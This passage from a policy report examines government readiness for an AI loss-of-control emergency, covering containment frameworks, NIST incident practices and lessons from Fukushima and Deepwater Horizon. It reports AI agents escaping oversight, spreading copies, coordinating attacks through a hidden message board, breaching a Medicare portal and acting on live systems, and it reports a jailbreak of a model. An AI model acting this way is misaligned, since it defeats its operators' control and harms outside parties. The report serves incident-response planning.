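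The most detailed plan for the emergency itself is Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, published in May. He starts from cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly but possible, and divides them by cause. An accidental loss of control comes from the way systems interact, for example when many AI agents compete for electricity or money faster than people can follow. Breaking the connection between them ends it, so he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices plunge. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system is deliberately working against its operators and will adapt to what they do. For this he recommends measures that escalate through three classes:

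- **Class 0:** closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems and the use of other AI systems against the rogue one.
- **Class 1:** shutting down networks, denying the system computing power and coordinating with other countries.
- **Class 2:** shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic damage in order to prevent something worse.

Containment only stops the spread. Gruetzemacher argues that responders must then remove the threat before they lift any containment measure, because a surviving system could spread again, perhaps from dormant copies on scattered devices.

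The scheme puts the options in a sensible order, but officials need to know the cause before they can choose between its two branches. On the Friday call, nobody would know whether the agents had moved the files to escape or because their instructions were confused. Gruetzemacher leaves detection, verification and geopolitical consequences out of his framework. He argues that the response should still work when detection is poor. That may be true of a circuit breaker that trips automatically, but it is less plausible for Class 2, since no leader is likely to turn off a country's electricity on a guess.

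### What governments had published by late 2026

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, to add AI to existing incident-response guidance. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) still described their task as sketching the problem in *AI Incident Management*, their slides for a NIST workshop. NIST published the *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on 16 October 2026, fifteen months after the instruction. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's official term for all AI.

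According to a summary in The National Law Review, an "SI control incident" is an event in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules, controls or security measures their operator has set to define the task or keep people in charge. A near-miss falls short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The ten practices follow the stages of an incident.

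| Stage | Practices | Some of what operators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and the organization ready. | Give agents as little access as possible, and expect them to find any gap. Hold drills. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. | Watch the model, the software around it, the machine and the network. Keep agents away from the logs. |
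| Respond | 5. Collect and analyze evidence. 6. Shut down unwanted activity. | Save the model's weights and the logs. Stop the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones. |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting. | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with those affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Tell the public. | Contact the owners of every system the agents broke into, including those that were only a route to another. |

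This is a real playbook, and the company in the Friday scenario could use most of it. For instance, the agencies single out copying of model weights as a channel to watch. They also advise operators to check key facts with people and with models from a different family than the suspect model, which is a good reason to be wary of letting that model search for its own copies.

The definition, however, excludes an agent that acts on orders from an outside attacker, because the agencies treat its actions as instructed. On Friday the company would not know whether someone had hijacked its agents, so it could not be sure that it had a control incident. The definition also excludes the other half of the emergency, because a model that improved itself every six days with its operator's approval would be doing as instructed. None of the practices for detecting, stopping or reporting an incident would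 apply, however fast its abilities grew.

The practices also do little for the people an agent harms. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, points out that AI companies disclosed roughly 30 unauthorized actions by agents between July and October, and that about half reached an outside party. His company sells security, so he has an interest in drawing attention to the gap, but he is right that the agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train and test agents. NIST does plan to revise its main incident-response guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, because older procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

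Other governments are at an earlier stage or have aimed at a similar audience. Japan's AI Safety Institute has published an approach to incident response that assumes incidents are inevitable and focuses on spotting and containing them. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that his department would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute on ways to respond to and contain incidents involving agents (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). He also promised to change a cybersecurity bill to cover serious AI incidents and near-misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

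### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Almost immediately, it had to deal with an incident that Anthropic disclosed. A model the company was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. The department processed none of them. The task force said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the government's reaction may matter more than the applications.

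How far companies have to obey is uncertain. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the task force called reporting a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. A week later, the agencies behind the Key Practices told companies to meet their existing legal duties and then share the AI side of an incident voluntarily. Congress might settle the matter. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report a security incident. If the clock started when the company discovered the copied files, late on Thursday, it could wait until late on Sunday to call.

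*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) explains that the task force's 120 days began when it adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Its report to the president is therefore due about 12 February 2027, or 1 February if the days are counted from the announcement. The charter reportedly raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of breaches. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, leads a committee on reporting and response, which is to design a system of early warnings from companies. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

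An early-warning system would fix a real weakness, because officials cannot respond to something they don't know about. But the task force has not published a plan for what the president should do after a warning.

### What a head of government would still lack

Officials who gathered all these documents on Friday evening would find some help with each decision they faced, but much of it would be meant for other people.

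| Decision | Closest guidance | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an emergency? | Stix and colleagues' degrees of loss of control; Gruetzemacher's classes | A threshold that officials could apply on the first day |
| Should the company halt the model? | The Key Practices on shutting down agents | Whether an official can order a halt, and under what law |
| Should other countries cut off the rented machines? | Gruetzemacher's Class 1 | Who asks, and what the other governments have agreed to do |
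| What should the public hear? | The Key Practices on sharing information | What the government should say, as opposed to the company |

None of the guidance in the table deals with the six-day gains. The closest thing to a plan for them is a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the government specify in advance the thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that slowing research this way would do more good than harm, but they are sure it would be impossible without preparation, so a government that started on a Friday could not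 do it by Monday.

In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that includes a duty to run exercises on crises caused by advanced AI and to write plans for the government's response. Governments may also have secret plans, as they do for war, in which case they are more ready than the public record suggests. But a secret plan would not help a company or foreign government that had to act on it without having seen it.

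A Chatham House study, based on interviews and three past crises (the financial crisis of 2007–08, WannaCry and COVID-19), found that crises speed up the use of existing laws, forums and emergency procedures but rarely create them from nothing. In 2008, central banks and finance ministries already existed and knew how a banking panic spreads. In 2020, the World Health Organization was already weak and had no enforcement powers, so countries improvised separately. The study covers only three cases and focuses mainly on whether crises lead to lasting reform, but its finding fits the early response in 2008. The Federal Reserve lent to AIG under a power that Congress had granted in 1932, while the Treasury had to wait for a new law.

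During the 1988 worm outbreak, administrators had only their mailing lists, their telephones and whoever was at the Berkeley workshop. DARPA set up a response team, the first of its kind, after the worm was gone, and put it at a research institute that the Pentagon already funded.

If the same holds for AI, American officials who took the Friday call in late 2026 would have to rely on the Key Practices, general emergency powers written without AI in mind, and Michael's committee. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports, citing the White House's account of the October meeting, that the committee exists for 120 days. Unless the president extends it, a company that called in March 2027 would have to contact someone else.

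## When private firms hold the technical knowledge

In October 1962 the American government owned almost everything it needed to understand the threat from Cuba. An Air Force pilot photographed the island on 14 October, analysts at a CIA center in Washington identified the missiles on the 15th, and Kennedy heard the next morning. Companies had built the plane and its cameras, but the government employed the analysts and owned the photographs and the weapons Kennedy might have used. In an AI takeoff emergency, a few companies would hold the models, the logs of the models' actions, the test results and most of the experts who could interpret them, so officials might have to rely on the account of the company that caused the problem.

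Kennedy was in an unusually good position, however. Governments have often had to manage a disaster on a company's property with that company's engineers. Official inquiries into the Fukushima nuclear accident and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recorded what officials were able to find out, and when.

### Fukushima, March 2011

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned and ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japan's cabinet and parliament each set up an inquiry, and both reconstructed what information reached Prime Minister Naoto Kan's office.

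On Friday 11 March, the tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi about 50 minutes after the earthquake and cut off almost all its electricity. Late that afternoon, TEPCO told the regulator that it could not confirm whether water was reaching the cores of reactors 1 and 2. The government had a system for receiving readings from nuclear plants, but the link to this plant had failed, so officials depended on TEPCO's calls and faxes. For most of the evening, TEPCO's plant managers wrongly believed that an emergency cooling system was protecting reactor 1, when its fuel was probably already melting.

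Before dawn on Saturday, the government agreed that TEPCO should release steam from reactor 1 to lower the pressure. Hours passed without a release, and neither TEPCO's liaison staff at the prime minister's office nor the regulator could tell Kan why. He flew to the plant by helicopter and learned from its manager, Masao Yoshida, that workers without power had to open the valves by hand in dangerous radiation. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the government's Nuclear Safety Commission, had assured Kan that there would be no hydrogen explosion, but one wrecked the reactor 1 building that afternoon. Kan saw it on television about an hour later, before anyone had explained it to him.

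That evening a TEPCO liaison officer called Yoshida and told him to stop pumping seawater into the reactor because the prime minister had not yet approved it. Yoshida announced a halt over the company's video link but quietly told his staff to keep pumping. Neither the prime minister nor TEPCO's headquarters knew that the pumping had continued.

On Sunday, operators shut off the pump that was cooling reactor 3, and the plant's managers didn't learn of it for more than an hour. The reactor 3 building exploded on Monday morning. That night TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, telephoned ministers about moving staff out. They understood him to mean abandoning the plant, though parliament's inquiry found no evidence that TEPCO had planned to. At about 5:30 on Tuesday morning, Kan went to TEPCO's nearby headquarters and set up a joint command there. The company had had a live video link to the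 plant throughout. From then on, ministers and TEPCO managers could hear the same reports at the same time.

So the government could have got much of the information it lacked on Friday night by sending a minister across central Tokyo. But nobody had reliable readings from inside the reactors, and TEPCO did not confirm the meltdowns until May. A panel that TEPCO appointed reported in 2016 that Shimizu had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown" in the first days.

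Kan could call on plenty of nuclear engineers, and he brought in several from universities, but they could do little without data. American experts also lacked data. On 16 March Gregory Jaczko, the head of the US nuclear regulator, mistakenly told Congress that the pool holding used fuel at reactor 4 had run dry, and his agency advised Americans to stay 80 kilometers from the plant.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

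On 20 April 2010, gas from a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico exploded aboard the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven workers died, the rig sank two days later, and oil poured from the broken well about 1,500 meters below the surface. BP had the engineers, the undersea robots and the video of the leak. In May, reporters asked Admiral Thad Allen, who led the federal response, why the government did not push BP aside. He asked what he would replace the company with.

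The presidential commission that investigated the spill closely examined the estimates of how much oil was escaping. The Coast Guard first gave 1,000 barrels a day, relying on BP. On 28 April officials raised the figure to 5,000, based on one federal scientist's rough estimate, and kept it there for a month. BP released 30 seconds of video on 12 May, and the next day Steven Wereley, an engineer at Purdue University, told National Public Radio that his analysis suggested about 70,000. The government then formed a team of government and university scientists, led by Marcia McNutt, the director of the US Geological Survey. By 15 June the team estimated 35,000 to 60,000 barrels a day. Its final estimate was about 62,000 at the start, falling to 53,000 as the reservoir emptied.

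The low estimates mattered because officials were choosing how to stop the leak. In late May BP pumped heavy drilling mud into the well. Its engineers expected this method to fail if the flow was above 15,000 barrels a day, and the attempt failed. BP also had a reason to prefer low figures, since the law set fines by the barrel. In 2012 the company pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress and admitted that one of its executives had withheld higher estimates, though a jury later acquitted him.

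Steven Chu, the energy secretary and a Nobel laureate in physics, took a small group of scientists to BP's offices in Houston on 12 May, and hundreds more at the national laboratories worked on the problem. At first they mostly advised, but by July they were helping to make decisions. On 15 July BP closed a new cap on the well and the oil stopped, but officials feared that the well was damaged below the seabed and that the trapped oil would break out there. They had agreed that a pressure above 7,500 pounds per square inch would mean the well was sound, and that a pressure below 6,000 would mean it was leaking and had to be reopened, but the reading was about 6,600.

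Some government scientists wanted to reopen the well. Paul Hsieh, a Geological Survey hydrologist in California, worked overnight from a cell-phone photograph of the pressure graph. He showed that the reservoir could have lost enough oil to explain the reading even if the well was not leaking. The cap stayed shut, and his explanation proved correct.

### The suspect and the outside experts

TEPCO and BP were each both the main source of facts and the main suspect, so an AI company reporting on its own failure would not be new. The lesson of the 2010 oil spill is to get the company's data and have someone else interpret it. That worked because oil obeys the same physics in every well, so Wereley and Hsieh, who did not work for BP, could each check a vital number using a small amount of its data.

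Whether the lesson carries over to AI depends on what officials need to know. On the Friday call imagined earlier, they would want to know which rented computers had received the files. Any competent computer forensics specialist could work on that with the logs, and governments employ many of them. Officials would also want to know whether the model had moved the files deliberately and whether it would do so again. Few people anywhere have methods for answering those questions, many of them work for the companies, and the methods are unreliable. In the scenario, the company's own researchers no longer follow all the changes in the model. On these questions the government would be worse off than Kan was, because nuclear engineers at least knew what a reactor without cooling would do.

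After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied how the agents had worked together. Fortune (2026) reports that they concentrated on a secret message board that the agents had used to carry out the attack. Their work is evidence that a pool of AI experts exists outside the companies. But they published on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, and they could do the work only because OpenAI chose to cooperate. Outside experts also could not have helped on the day of the breach, because, according to the same article, OpenAI did not know about it until a week later.

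### From a Medicare portal to the prime minister

The Australian case mentioned earlier shows how such information is passed on, because the government had to give parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending at about four or five in the morning of 19 June in Canberra, still 18 June in the United States. The agent had none of the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to access another agency's data, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

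OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tips about security flaws. Staff noticed the message about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on the 15th. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it around the 19th.

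| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had a record of it | 54 |
| From OpenAI's record to its email | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |

Only the 29-day delay fits the usual complaint that companies keep what they know from governments. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was justifiably angry about it. For the first 54 days, however, OpenAI had the logs but had not understood them, and an intruder had entered a server belonging to the Australian government. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that investigators will also ask why the government's own systems missed the intrusion.

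A legal deadline would help with the middle stage. Fortune (2026), in a September article on another incident involving a German wiki, explains that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such events, while the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the worst within two. A 15-day limit running from 12 August would have brought the Australian email forward by two weeks. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, or kept the email from arriving in a public inbox at 2:42 in the morning.

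### The order that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the American government acted against a company within about a day of a warning, then spent the following weeks arguing about whether the warning was sound.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organizations that used it to find and fix security flaws. Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model to get around its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in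 Anthropic. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that at one o'clock on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a formal order that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and the models were offline by ten that night. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick was acting at President Trump's direction. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick to say the order meant taking the models down, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

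The technical basis for the order was mainly Amazon's report. An American official told Axios that the government ran its own tests "once it became apparent that the issue needed to be addressed", so it is unclear whether any came before the order. Officials may also have had other reasons. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, write that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. By then officials had learned that Anthropic had given about 50 more organizations access to an earlier Mythos model, including a South Korean telecom company they suspected of links to China.

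People on the two sides disagree about almost every important point:

- **How serious the jailbreak was.** Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight of the other models the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. More than 100 security experts signed an open letter that made a similar argument, as SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* recounts. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, however, the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.
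- **Whether Anthropic refused to act.** David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Amodei did, Fortune (2026) reported on 14 June. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details.
- **Whether a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak.** The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected so. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* adds that their evidence was unclear and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it.
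- **Whether the order was legal.** Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly available AI.

The critics have better public evidence about the jailbreak, since anyone with access to those other models could repeat the test. The officials who disagreed spoke anonymously and gave reporters no results to check. Still, even if the critics are right about the jailbreak, officials may have been right to worry about who had access to Mythos.

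Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The official told Axios that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. Its final fix blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Lutnick allowed some trusted American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

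Those 18 days were spent on a fairly narrow question about a model that government testers could use themselves. In the Friday scenario, the company would have no public product to withdraw, and an export order would come after the encrypted files had gone abroad.

### Testing agreements and access to models

The remedy governments have tried longest is testing models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and its staff share the results so companies can fix the gaps. This gives a government people who already know how to examine a model and whom to call at each company. But the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal one that OpenAI was evaluating, so tests before release would come too late to catch such a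 break-in.

The institute's access is also voluntary, and it depends on Washington as well as on the companies. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organization outside the United States had that model. He also said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their newest models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that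 "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

In October the White House restored British access after lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. LBC says Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the American request, but de Zoete's letter, as ITPro describes it, does not go that far. Either way, a close ally with what may be the world's best-funded testing institute lost some access and needed weeks of diplomacy to get it back. A British prime minister who received the Friday call might not have that long, and most other countries have much less to bargain with.

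### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

Outside evaluators who work inside a company all year could avoid some of this delay. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic had already promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and to assign staff to work with them.

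An evaluator who already had access to the logs and knew the engineers would not need six weeks to start answering questions. But being on site is not enough. Japan's regulator had inspectors at Fukushima Daiichi when the earthquake struck. They left early on Saturday, and the few who went back on Sunday left again on Monday, so the government lost its own observers during the worst days. A promise in an essay does not secure what an embedded evaluator would need, which is access to data that does not depend on the company's goodwill during a crisis, a duty to stay, and the right to call the government without asking first.

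The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is weaker still as an emergency measure. It is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor could help before an emergency, for instance by checking how quickly a company reads its agents' logs, which is where most of the Australian delay arose.

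### Hiring, compelling and borrowing experts

A government that lacks technical knowledge can try to get it by hiring experts, compelling a company to hand over what it knows, or borrowing people from elsewhere. Governments have done all three, but rarely within a few days.

| What the government needed | How long it took |
|---|---|
| Expert reading of the Cuban photographs, 1962 | 1 day from the flight |
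| A seat at TEPCO's headquarters, 2011 | Almost 4 days from the earthquake |
| Anthropic's engineers in Washington, 2026 | 2 days from the order |
| A fix to Fable 5 that federal testers accepted, 2026 | 18 days from the order |
| Its own scientists in BP's offices, 2010 | 22 days from the explosion |
| A reasonably accurate figure for the oil leak, 2010 | 56 days from the explosion |
| A testing institute with about 100 staff, Britain | Nearly 3 years from its creation |

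Hiring is the slowest of the three because the companies can pay far more and specialists need time to learn a new institution. Compulsion can be fast when the government wants to stop something, as the Fable 5 order showed, but getting information is harder. In August, Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. Casar's office asked the company to publish its logs and say when it had learned of the breach, both by 24 August. Ryan later said that OpenAI had refused to say whether it knew of similar cases. According to Casar's follow-up letter, OpenAI replied by pointing to its own published accounts and the work of METR and Redwood. Members of Congress cannot force an answer by letter. Officials with a court order would do better, but they would still need to know which records to demand and have somebody to read them.

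That leaves borrowing, which is the quickest way to get people who understand these models. The two-day entry for Anthropic's engineers is encouraging, but they worked for the company under suspicion. Engineers from a rival would know the technology nearly as well and would have no wish to make the first company look blameless. But they might want it to fail, and neither company would readily expose its secrets to the other. Officials could manage these problems with contracts, confidentiality rules and security clearances, but nobody can finish those over a weekend.

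In 2010, Hsieh could answer in one night because he was already a government scientist and somebody sent him the graph. By the time he joined the work, nearly three months into the spill, the government had its own people in Houston and could get the readings from BP.

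## When AI capability changes faster than a government can decide

The third claimed difference is that, in a fast takeoff, facts could go out of date before a decision based on them took effect. Government experts could spend a night testing an AI model and then report on one that the company had already replaced. Paul Hsieh also had only one night to explain the pressure reading from BP's well, but the well was still the same in the morning. Governments have already faced events that are over in minutes and deadlines a few hours away, which are different problems that people often have in mind when they say that AI moves too fast for governments.

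### Fast events, short deadlines and changing threats

A nuclear missile from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, and the president might have less than ten minutes of that to decide whether to retaliate. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defense headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet attack because data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected the missiles, found nothing, and ended the alarm within minutes. They could work so quickly because they already knew how fast missiles fly and which instruments detect them.

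The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 happened too fast for anyone to decide how to respond. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of that in the next twenty. Regulators traced the fall to a large automated sale of stock futures in a nervous market. The fall stopped after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers halted trading in those futures for five seconds, under a rule programmed beforehand.

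The coronavirus spread over weeks, but fast enough that a wrong estimate of its growth rate mattered. In mid-March 2020, British government advisers thought infections were doubling every five or six days. About a week later, they revised that to three or four days. Over the thirteen days before Boris Johnson's stay-at-home order, infections would have grown about fivefold on the earlier estimate and about thirteenfold on the later one. But the virus's effects on patients had not changed, so what doctors had learned in Italy in February was still true in London in late March.

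Threats sometimes change during a crisis. Two days after a researcher stopped WannaCry by buying a domain name that it checked, a version appeared that checked a different name, and another researcher bought that one. The new version had no new capabilities. Nuclear weapons gained far more power, but over years. The largest test explosion grew from about 20 kilotons in 1945 to about 10 megatons in 1952, doubling roughly every ten months. At that rate it would have grown by 3% in thirteen days, the length of the Cuban missile crisis. A threat that became much more capable within days would have no real precedent, so it matters whether AI could do this.

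### How much can change during a decision

A decision cycle is the time from a government's first warning until its chosen action takes effect. If a decision cycle lasts *D* days and some measure of AI capability doubles every *T* days, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*) over the cycle. The table shows this factor for four durations from the crises described so far.

| Time | Doubling every 120 days | Doubling every 7 days | Doubling every 2 days |
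|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (the order against Fable 5) | 1.01 times | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 days (from the Friday call to Monday) | 1.02 times | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 13 days (the Cuban Missile Crisis) | 1.08 times | 3.6 times | 90 times |
| 92 days (from the Medicare breach to the prime minister's office) | 1.7 times | 9,000 times | 70 trillion times |

The last two figures in the bottom row are unrealistic, because nothing keeps doubling every few days for three months. For shorter periods, as a rough rule, capability grows by less than 10% during a decision cycle if its doubling time is more than about seven times as long as the cycle.

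By that rule, a thirteen-day decision would still have been quick enough in 2026. A common measure of AI capability, from the research group METR, is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Chan and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. In May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that a similar measure was doubling in a little over four months. At these recent rates, the length grows by 8% to 11% in thirteen days, which officials would hardly notice.

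The earlier Friday scenario is much faster. The company's model makes three months' worth of gains in six days, about fifteen times the usual pace, so capability would double in about eight days instead of 120. It would grow by about a quarter between the call and Monday morning, and about threefold in thirteen days. Officials could still rely on most of Friday's facts if they decided by Monday, but not if they took two weeks.

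How fast AI capability grows depends on how it is measured. Ord notes that chess programs improve steadily on the usual rating scale but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. He also points out that METR's measure could rise without limit if a model stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task tested, even if it lacked other important skills. A model that scores 3.6 times as high is therefore not 3.6 times as dangerous. Officials mainly need to know whether it can now do something it could not do on Friday, such as get past a particular defense. If it was already close to doing so, an 8% gain might be enough.

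### When each doubling is shorter than the last

The table assumes a fixed doubling time, but people worry that recursive self-improvement will shorten it. Suppose the first doubling takes 120 days and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before it (the 80% is invented). The first ten doublings would take about 536 days, and the eleventh would take just under 13. The infinite series adds up to 120/(1 − 0.8) = 600 days, so all the doublings after the tenth would fit into about 64 days.

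A government that needed thirteen days to decide would keep up for most of that time. Halfway through, on day 300, capability would still grow by only about 15% during a decision. Anyone who judged the danger by whether recent decisions had kept pace would therefore find little wrong until quite late. Someone who recorded how long each doubling took could see after three or four doublings that they were getting shorter, six to eight months before a doubling took less time than a decision.

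A supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper contains a similar series based on real estimates. It counts only software improvements and starts once AI systems do all of the research. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before, so after about a year and a half progress is ten times as fast as today. If the series continued, doublings would drop below 13 days after about 520 days, about 50 days before the series would end.

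The 76% comes from a formula that economists use for innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the software, *E* is the amount of research effort, λ is how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and β is how much harder new ideas are to find as the easy ones run out. If AI systems do all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so Chan and colleagues assume that *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, meaning the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1.

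Chan and colleagues take their values from earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Averaged over three areas of AI research, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If λ were 0.8 and β were 1, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last. If the first took 120 days, the eleventh would take 480, and self-improvement would keep slowing even though AI was still doing all the work.

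The evidence that *r* is above 1 is weak. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges for two of the three areas extend well below 1, in one case to 0.38. The data also come from years in which companies were adding computing power very quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on more chips. Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and a few much more capable researchers might contribute more than the formula allows for.

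### Why capability may come in jumps

Nobody in this literature seems to expect infinitely many doublings in 64 days, and Ord explains why they could not happen if the self-improvement loop has a minimum generation time, his term for how long one turn of the loop takes. If no turn can take less than, say, a week, only finitely many turns fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains become. Infinitely many turns can fit into a finite time only if generation times shrink toward zero fast enough. Turns of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year and so on would all fit into one year. Turns of a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a year and so on also shrink toward zero, but their total length grows without limit.

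Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Engineers can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software accounts for only a small part of the model's capability. Better methods for the main training run take months, and new chipmaking machines can take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a faster steady rate and finally level off. The faster steady rate would determine how much capability grew while a government was deciding. If capability doubled every 30 days, it would grow by 35% during a thirteen-day decision, and if it doubled every five days, it would grow sixfold.

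AI progress can come in steps, because a long training run can take three months or more and the new model may be much better than the old one on the day it is ready. Suppose capability doubles every 120 days on average, but all of the gain arrives with a new model every six months. A government that began a thirteen-day decision on a random day would have a 93% chance of seeing no change before it finished, and a 7% chance of seeing capability nearly triple. This example exaggerates, because companies also improve their models between the big steps. It still suggests that on the Friday call, it may be more useful to ask when the next model is due than how fast progress is.

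The doubling arithmetic leaves out several other things that could slow the loop:

- **Computing power.** Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips. If experiments need more chips in proportion as training runs grow, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether they do.
- **Data.** Companies can have models practice on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers quickly. In biology, the checks may be slow and expensive laboratory work.
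- **Tasks that AI does badly.** Nobody has good data on which parts of research will resist automation, or on how much they would hold back the rest.

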